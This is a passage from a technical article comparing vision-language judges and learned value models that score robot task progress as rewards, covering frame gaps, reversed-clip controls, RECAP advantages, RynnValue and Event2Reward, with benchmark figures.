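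RoboMeter's advantage on these cases comes from seeing the frames around the change, not from a longer gap between two images. Since it reads complete recordings, it may also benefit from later frames, which a robot doesn't have mid-attempt. Reading many frames together is also fast. On 100 videos averaging 75 seconds, sampled once per second, RoboMeter took 46 seconds and a Robo-Dopamine model of the same size took 29 minutes. Processing several comparisons at once cut Robo-Dopamine's time to about 8 minutes.

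### Playing the frames backwards

A judge can get the direction right without understanding the motion, by recognising an opening scene or using the length of the clip. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, drew 120 rising and 120 falling intervals from RoboPulse++. Of these, 97 rising intervals but only 3 falling ones were at the beginning of their recording. Clip length also differed between the two labels.

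Each judge received up to 12 evenly spaced frames from the interval, including the first and last, and gave one answer about the whole interval. It then received the same frames in reverse. If a judge reads the motion, its answer should change from falling to rising. If it guesses from clip length, its answer will stay the same because both clips are equally long.

| Judge | Falls recognised in normal order | Falls recognised with the correct answer in reverse too |
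|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 76% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 78% | 62% |

Between a tenth and a fifth of the correct answers about falls didn't hold after the reversal. Even so, these models recognised far more falls than the general models in the RoboPulse++ results. They are newer, but the question is also much easier, because the two ends of an interval usually differ more than two frames a second apart do. As Zhao and Yang note, the accuracies aren't directly comparable.

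Playing clips backwards is an imperfect control. A falling block becomes one that rises into the gripper by itself, and a judge may not count that as progress because it looks impossible. The test also uses clips that people have already cut to contain change in only one direction. A reward system has to work without those cuts, and a window that includes both a gain and a loss may have no single correct direction. Zhao and Yang also found a third value in the published labels, which a maintainer of the dataset said meant no change. They used only the rises and falls.

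### Noticing that progress has been lost

Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on RRM-Bench-1K, their set of 1,117 annotated videos of robots running learned policies. Under its labels, a robot that puts a book on a shelf loses credit for the book if it then knocks the shelf over. The benchmark scores every one-second step in which the task state changes, so it counts sudden losses of progress, which RoboPulse++ does not.

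All the judges have difficulty recognising falls. Seven recent general models recognised between 21% and 47% of falls in pair style, but only 8% to 24% in sequence style. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, dropped from 36% to 24%, but 74% of the falls it predicted in sequence style were real, compared with 33% in pair style. On RoboPulse++, the older general models similarly missed more falls but raised fewer false alarms in sequence style.

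The false alarm rate is high because only about one scored step in ten is a fall, judging from the published figures. In pair style, GPT-6.1 Sol recognises 92% of rises, but rises are so common that the ones it misreads outnumber the falls it detects. If a robot received the model's answers as rewards, most of the penalties for losing progress would be for useful movements.

The specialised models are no better on this measure. With a single camera, the 3-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine model recognised 41% of rises and 40% of falls, far below Robo-Dopamine's 80% accuracy on RoboPulse's small hops. The comparison is inexact because the recordings differ and an unchanged score counts as a miss, but it suggests that small hops from clean demonstrations are much easier to judge than one-second steps from a robot that is making mistakes. With more cameras, the same model recognised 59% of rises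 and 48% of falls, so adding cameras may improve accuracy on short steps without lengthening the gap.

Judges do better when a robot loses something it had already achieved, as in the shelf example. Every general model and most of the specialised single-camera models predicted a fall more often at these losses than across the videos as a whole. RoboMeter and the 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine 2.0 recognised more than half of these losses. But such losses are rare in the data, where most falls follow a failed attempt or a dropped object.

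Liang and colleagues plot nine judges' scores for an attempt in which the robot knocks over the shelf. Five take back the credit they had given, while two end with a higher score than before the accident. One of those two, VLAC-Cut, has the best balance of missed falls in progress and false alarms among the specialised single-camera judges, yet it detects few cases in which finished work is undone. A good average on falls therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice these cases.

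Placing an object in the wrong spot causes a different kind of error. The general models recognised falls in progress after a wrong placement barely more often than they predicted a fall at any other time, and no specialised model recognised more than half. The arm carries the object smoothly and releases it, which looks like success unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. A wider gap makes the movement more visible, but these judges could already see it.

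## Rewards that cover several actions: multi-step advantages, segments and seconds to completion

Judges assess large changes more reliably than small ones, so a designer may prefer to keep the gap long and recover the lost credit for individual actions elsewhere. RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, does this by subtracting the time the progress took.

### RECAP: progress minus elapsed time

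*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used RECAP to train a robot policy to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The training data combined human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by operators who took over when the robot made a mistake.

RECAP's value model, V, receives the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many steps remain until success. The prediction is negative and scaled by the task's maximum length, so it runs from −1 to 0, and 0 means that the task is finished. The advantage of action a_t, taken when the robot observes o_t, is then

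A(o_t, a_t) = r_t + … + r_(t+N−1) + V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t).

This is the multi-step return from earlier, without a discount and with the starting value subtracted. (Strictly, the advantage is the average over all the ways the attempt could continue, and one recording gives a single sample of it.)

A value that counts the remaining steps corresponds to a reward of −1 for every step before success, so the N rewards add up to −N, ignoring scaling. If V predicts 120 remaining steps now and 70 after the robot has taken 40 more steps, the predicted number has dropped by 50 in 40 steps, and the advantage is +10. If V predicts 90 instead, the number has dropped by only 30, and the advantage is −10.

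Subtracting elapsed time changes how a long gap affects the reward for a mistake. In the earlier block example, the drop undid 0.1 of the task, or 20 steps of work, while each of the other steps added one. The table shows the same stretches of video in steps of work.

| N | Change in remaining work over a stretch with the drop | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 steps more | −21 |
| 10 | 11 steps more | −21 |
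| 20 | 1 step more | −21 |
| 40 | 19 steps less | −21 |

A plain 40-frame comparison gave a positive reward to the stretch that included the drop. The advantage is negative at every N, because the 40 steps brought only 19 steps of progress instead of the expected 40.

Neither this loss nor the error in the two value estimates grows with N. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 steps, which matches the earlier σ of 0.05, the advantage has the right sign about 93% of the time at any N. A large N therefore doesn't help detect a sudden mistake, but it does help detect differences that build up slowly. For example, an arm that works 25% faster than the value model predicts has an advantage of +0.25 after one step, where the sign is right 51% of the time, and +10 after 40 steps, where it is right 76% of the time.

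Every recorded action gets its own advantage, but the windows of neighbouring actions mostly overlap. With N at 40, the drop falls into the window of the action that opened the gripper and the windows of the 39 actions before it, so all 40 have an advantage of −21. Some of the 39 earlier actions may have contributed to the drop, for example if the gripper closed off-centre two seconds before the block slipped. The others were harmless but get the same penalty. The overlapping rewards discussed earlier used windows that extended backwards in time, so they penalized the actions after the drop instead.

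V's binned output is another reason to avoid very small values of N. During training, RECAP sorts the true values into 201 bins. If the bins are evenly spaced and the longest attempt takes five minutes, each bin covers 1.5 seconds, so most neighbouring frames have the same label. The model can still represent smaller differences by dividing its probability between two bins, as TimeRewarder does, but RECAP's labels don't directly train it to do this.

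"Expected" progress means the progress that followed similar situations in the recorded attempts. The value model learns from how long those attempts took, so a movement that counts as fast among clumsy attempts may count as average once the robot has improved and the model has trained on the new recordings.

### Reducing the advantage to good or bad

RECAP reduces each advantage to a label, "good" or "bad", which discards the advantage's size. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with each action's label as an extra input. After training, setting the label to "good" gives the improved policy. Amin and colleagues prefer this to weighting each action by its advantage, which in effect ignores much of the data.

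The label limits the harm one bad estimate can do. If the value model makes an error on an image and the advantage comes out at −200 instead of −5, the label is the same. If an error turns a positive advantage negative, the action gets the wrong label, but it stays in the training data and the policy learns it as an example of bad behaviour.

Smaller random errors do less damage than one might expect. Amin and colleagues build on a known result about the policy

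π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) × p(I | A)^β,

where π_ref is the policy that produced the data, I is the event that the action counts as an improvement, and β sets how strongly this matters. The new policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old one if p(I | A) increases with the true advantage A. Now suppose that a label is "good" whenever A + ε exceeds a threshold c, where ε is the error. The probability of a good label is the probability that ε is larger than c − A. This still increases with A, as long as the error has the same distribution for every action. Noise turns a sharp threshold into a gradual one, and the guarantee survives.

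The improvement shrinks, however. Suppose the old policy chooses two actions equally often, one with an advantage of +10 and the other −10, and that the error is 14 and the threshold is zero. The better action gets a good label 76% of the time and the worse one 24%. With β at 1, the new policy chooses the better action 76% of the time instead of 50%. If the advantages were +0.25 and −0.25, as they might be over a single step, it would choose the better action only 51% of the time.

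This argument fails if the error depends on the action. If the value model scores closing the gripper beside the block as it would a grasp, the label will be "good" every time the arm does this, and training will reinforce the mistake. The label also doesn't record how serious a mistake was, so a slightly slow movement and a dropped cup can get the same label.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These results come from the whole method, including the operators' corrections, so they aren't evidence for a particular N.

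### Action chunks set a lower limit

A policy that outputs action chunks also limits how finely a reward can assign credit. Suppose the arm in the block video chooses ten movements at a time and executes them all before its next observation, so it makes one decision per second. If a system scored every frame, the learner would add up ten rewards for that one decision. The sum would exactly equal the ten-frame comparison if the rewards came from a per-frame progress model, but with a pair judge it would contain ten errors instead of one.

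Scores within a chunk are useful only if the system can use them. A robot could stop a chunk early when progress falls. A learner that adjusts each movement in a chunk separately could use the scores to identify which one went wrong. Training on recordings can also keep or discard individual movements, however long the original chunks were. But a learner that treats the chunk as a single choice gains nothing from a frame gap shorter than the chunk.

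A scoring gap longer than one chunk can give less precise feedback to a learner that makes one decision per chunk. If the gap covers three chunks, three decisions share a reward, even if only two of them were good. The length of a chunk is therefore a natural scoring gap for such a learner. RynnValue and Event2Reward, two recent systems, compute their rewards at chunk boundaries.

### RynnValue: seconds to completion

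*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, also predicts the remaining time, but in seconds and without dividing by the length of the task. Its model trained on more than 7,000 hours of robot, simulation and human video, cut into about 3 million clips. Each frame's label is the number of seconds until the task is complete.

A second is the same length in a short task and a long one, whereas a tenth of the progress may take one second or one minute. But labels in seconds, like other time labels, are affected by pauses and the operator's pace. Liang and colleagues, whose benchmark included RynnValue, found that step-by-step rewards generally track the course of an attempt more closely than they track the state of the task.

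During training, RynnValue takes eight frames of a clip at once. It predicts the seconds to completion for each frame and the signed time from each frame to the next in the list. The frames are in random order half of the time, and otherwise they mostly move forward in time with occasional steps back. If the list contains the frames at 12, 3 and 15 seconds, the signed times are −9 and +12. The training gap can therefore be anything from a fraction of a second to almost the whole clip, in either direction.

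The eight frames are also irregularly spaced in time. If they were always evenly spaced over a 14-second clip, the remaining times would be 14, 12, 10 and so on down to zero, and the model could learn this pattern instead of using the images. Huang and colleagues tested this by training a version on evenly spaced frames. They ranked attempts at the same task by the predicted time remaining at the last frame, then compared this ranking with human labels for failed, poor and successful attempts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Even spacing lowered τ from 0.704 to 0.207. Without ties, this would mean ordering 60% of the pairs correctly instead of 85%.

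Presenting the frames only in chronological order lowered the score further, to 0.159. Removing the prediction of signed time between frames lowered it less, to 0.578.

These effects are among the largest the papers report for a choice of training frames. However, the experiment changed how regular the training gaps were, not their typical length. It also ranked whole attempts by their last frame, so it doesn't show how accurately the model measures change over one second, which the robot's reward depends on.

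### One reward per second

In Huang and colleagues' online experiments, the robot moves at 10 steps per second and makes a new decision every 10 steps. Those 10 steps share one reward, which compares scores one second apart. For each score, the model receives four images evenly spaced from the start of the attempt to the current moment. After 30 seconds the images are 10 seconds apart, so an event can happen between two of them without appearing in either.

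Huang and colleagues compute the reward from only the predicted time to completion, so the rewards add up consistently. The model also outputs the signed time between two frames, but the reward doesn't use it.

Let v be the predicted seconds to completion. The potential is Φ = −v, and the robot receives −1 for every decision until the task is done, plus

κ(γΦ_(t+1) − Φ_t), with κ = 0.1.

One second of work at the expected pace adds about 0.1, so the fixed penalty of −1 still makes up most of the reward. If the block falls and v rises by two seconds, the shaping reward is about −0.2. A slip that the robot corrects within the same second doesn't change the reward unless it leaves the task behind schedule.

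The model's resolution also depends on how much time remains. Its 256 output values cover 0 to 636 seconds, with 119 of them below 10 seconds and only 13 between 100 and 200. Near the end of a task, a one-second change spans several values. With two or three minutes left, neighbouring values are about eight seconds apart, so a one-second change appears only as small shifts in probability. Rewards early in a long task are therefore probably less reliable.

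Four real tasks, with 20 trials each, tested the rewards. The average success rates were:

| Reward | Learning from the robot's own attempts | Learning from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| RynnValue and success signal | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| RoboMeter and success signal | 52.5% | 63.8% |
| Success signal only | 48.8% | 22.5% |

Some of RynnValue's large lead over RoboMeter, about 20 points, may come from its stronger shaping reward. RoboMeter's progress runs from 0 to 1 with κ at 1, so one second of steady progress on a 25-second task earns a shaping reward of 0.04, compared with about 0.1 for RynnValue. Huang and colleagues kept both values of κ fixed across the tasks. They also fixed the interval at one second in the online experiments and did not compare it with others.

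The difference was smallest when the robot had to put a box in a drawer, with 70% for RynnValue and 65% for RoboMeter in online learning. The reward models had only side-camera images of this task. A secure grasp can look the same as a loose one from that angle, and changing the frame gap would not fix that.

Learning from recordings weighted actions, whereas RECAP labels them. The weight of an action with advantage A was exp(10A), capped at 100, which it reached at an advantage of about 0.46. Below the cap, an error of 0.1 in A changed the weight by a factor of 2.7. This makes the method more sensitive than RECAP to small errors, although the cap limits the effect of the largest ones.

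### Choosing between whole chunks

Another way to deal with shared credit is to compare several chunks before the robot executes any of them. Huang and colleagues had a model propose four chunks of 16 movements, each with a generated 0.53-second video of what would happen. RynnValue scored the predicted change over each video, and the robot executed the chunk with the highest score.

All four chunks start from the same frame, so misreading that frame affects them almost equally and doesn't change the ranking. The robot also has to accept or reject the 16 movements together, so nobody needs to work out which of them caused the progress. On two tasks, the robot succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with this selection, 27 without it, and 29 with RoboMeter as the judge.

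The comparison depends on the generated videos being accurate. It also increased the time per decision from 0.15 seconds to about 1.44. Each chunk took 0.53 seconds to execute, so the robot spent most of its time waiting.

### A 50-step window for filtering

Huang and colleagues used a much longer gap to remove poor movements from demonstrations. For each frame, they summed the one-step changes in progress over the next 50 steps, multiplying each successive change by a further factor of 0.98. They kept the frame if the sum was positive.

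Without the factor of 0.98, this would be a plain 50-frame comparison. With it, the method compares the current score to a weighted average of the next 50 scores, in which the last score has a weight of 37%. When progress is steady, the result is the same as for a plain comparison across about 32 frames. Averaging also reduces the error at the far end of the window. If the score errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the total error is about 1.07σ, compared with 1.41σ for a plain comparison.

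Each frame has its own result, but the windows overlap, and the filter doesn't subtract elapsed time as RECAP does. In the block example, even the action that opens the gripper would pass. The 50 steps would normally add up to 0.159 after weighting, and the drop reduces this by 0.105 to +0.054. RECAP's advantage for the same action is −21 steps. A filter that keeps every action followed by some net progress removes long stretches of useless movement but may keep short mistakes that the robot soon corrects.

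Filtering raised the average success rate of a policy trained on all four tasks from 35.0% to 42.5%. Success in placing bread in a basket rose from 30% to 70%, but success with the drawer fell from 40% to 0%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the filter removed useful movements in the drawer task because the camera didn't show the grasp clearly. They didn't test other window lengths.

### Event2Reward: comparisons placed at events

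*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) changes which moments the judge compares during training. Its model learns from time labels on clean successes, as many others do. For attempts with problems, it learns only whether progress at one moment should be higher than, lower than or about the same as at another.

Annotators mark four kinds of events: a pause in progress, a loss that the robot recovers from, a loss that it doesn't recover from, and a point after which the robot achieves nothing more. Each event has a reference moment and an interval. Suppose the gripper holds the block at frame 70, drops it at frame 71 and lifts it again at frame 95. Frame 70 is the reference, frame 95 is the recovery, and training uses up to eight frames in between that show the loss.

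If p is the predicted progress, the penalty for a frame t in this interval is

max(0, p_t − min(p_70, p_95) + 0.1)².

If the scores at frames 70 and 95 are 0.40 and 0.38, a frame between them must score 0.28 or less to avoid a penalty. A score of 0.35 gets a penalty of 0.07², or 0.0049. The margin of 0.1 is a training setting, not an estimate of how much progress was lost, so nobody has to decide whether a dropped block leaves the task 20% or 25% complete. The required margin is smaller when the reference scores are close to zero. For a pause, the penalty starts when the score moves more than 0.02 away from the reference.

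The comparison points therefore depend on events rather than elapsed time. The gap between them in training can be as short as a slip or as long as a pause, and some of the pauses that Nie and colleagues show last more than 20 seconds. Unlike Robo-Dopamine's keyframes, these events mark where an actual attempt went wrong.

The boundaries are approximate. A language model and a human annotated each attempt independently, and in the audit of one large source, an attempt went to a third reviewer if their boundaries differed by at least 10% of its length. In the 20-second block video, the two could disagree by almost two seconds without a review. A difference of that size matters little for a long pause but could misplace a short slip. Losses followed by recovery also make up only about 3.5% of the examples in the main training stage on robot attempts, compared with about 24% for periods without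 further progress.

The model also takes a short history of five images about 0.1 seconds apart. During training it learns to classify progress in this history as rising, stable or falling. Most of the labelled examples come from successful recordings, with the images played forwards for rising, one image repeated for stable, and the images played backwards for falling. This task may help the model detect short-term changes, but the reward uses only the progress score.

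### Events against preferences

Nie and colleagues also tested whether comparisons within an attempt are more useful than comparisons between attempts. For a comparison between attempts, called a preference, the model is given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and learns which is better. Every action in an attempt then shares one label, so the label covers the longest stretch possible when training a judge.

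All versions started from the same model, already trained on time labels, and then trained further on different signals. Each version supplied rewards for four long simulated tasks, with five runs per task. The middle column gives the normalised area under the learning curve (AUC), which is the average success rate over the whole training period. The margins are standard deviations across the five runs.

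| Further training of the judge | Mean AUC | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels and event relations | 36.7% ± 7.8 | 74.7% ± 14.2 |
| Time labels and preferences | 19.4% ± 14.3 | 46.9% ± 30.5 |
| Time labels only | 19.6% ± 10.1 | 46.1% ± 15.2 |
| Same data as event relations, but without their penalty | 19.1% ± 7.6 | 53.0% ± 14.8 |
| Event relations only | 8.3% ± 7.9 | 17.9% ± 14.6 |

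Adding relations nearly doubled the AUC, while adding preferences had no clear effect. The version without the penalty shows that the gain came from the relations, not from how the training examples were mixed.

The preference model chose the successful attempt in 95% of unseen comparisons, averaged over ten tasks. But it made these choices with a separate output, while the robot's reward came from the progress score. Training on preferences could change that score only through the parts of the network that both outputs share, whereas training on relations changed it directly. The experiment is therefore good evidence for directly training the score that becomes the reward, but weaker evidence that preferences contain too little information about single actions.

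Time labels keep the scores spread out. The model trained further on relations alone gave almost every frame a score near zero, and its scores within an attempt spanned only 0.002 on average. It put many of the compared frames in the right order, but the differences were far too small to guide the robot.

Even the best version was far from reliable. On 46 unseen attempts where the robot lost progress and never recovered it, the score after the loss was below the reference in only 54% of comparisons, up from 42% with time labels alone. The learner can evidently still benefit from scores this unreliable.

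### Which actions share the reward

The robot doesn't need event annotations once it starts learning. Nie and colleagues compare the progress scores at the two ends of each action chunk, so five movements share a reward in the simulated tasks and 25 in the real object-manipulation tasks. A drop near the end of a chunk lowers the reward for every movement in it. If the arm loses and regains its grip within one chunk, the reward doesn't change.

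On three real insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, policies trained for 30 minutes with Event2Reward succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for RoboMeter and 23.3% for the success signal alone. On three manipulation tasks with 25-movement chunks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. The two sets of tasks differ in much more than chunk length, so these results can't show which length is better. Nie and colleagues varied the judge's training signals but kept chunk length fixed within each set-up and didn't test a different scoring gap.
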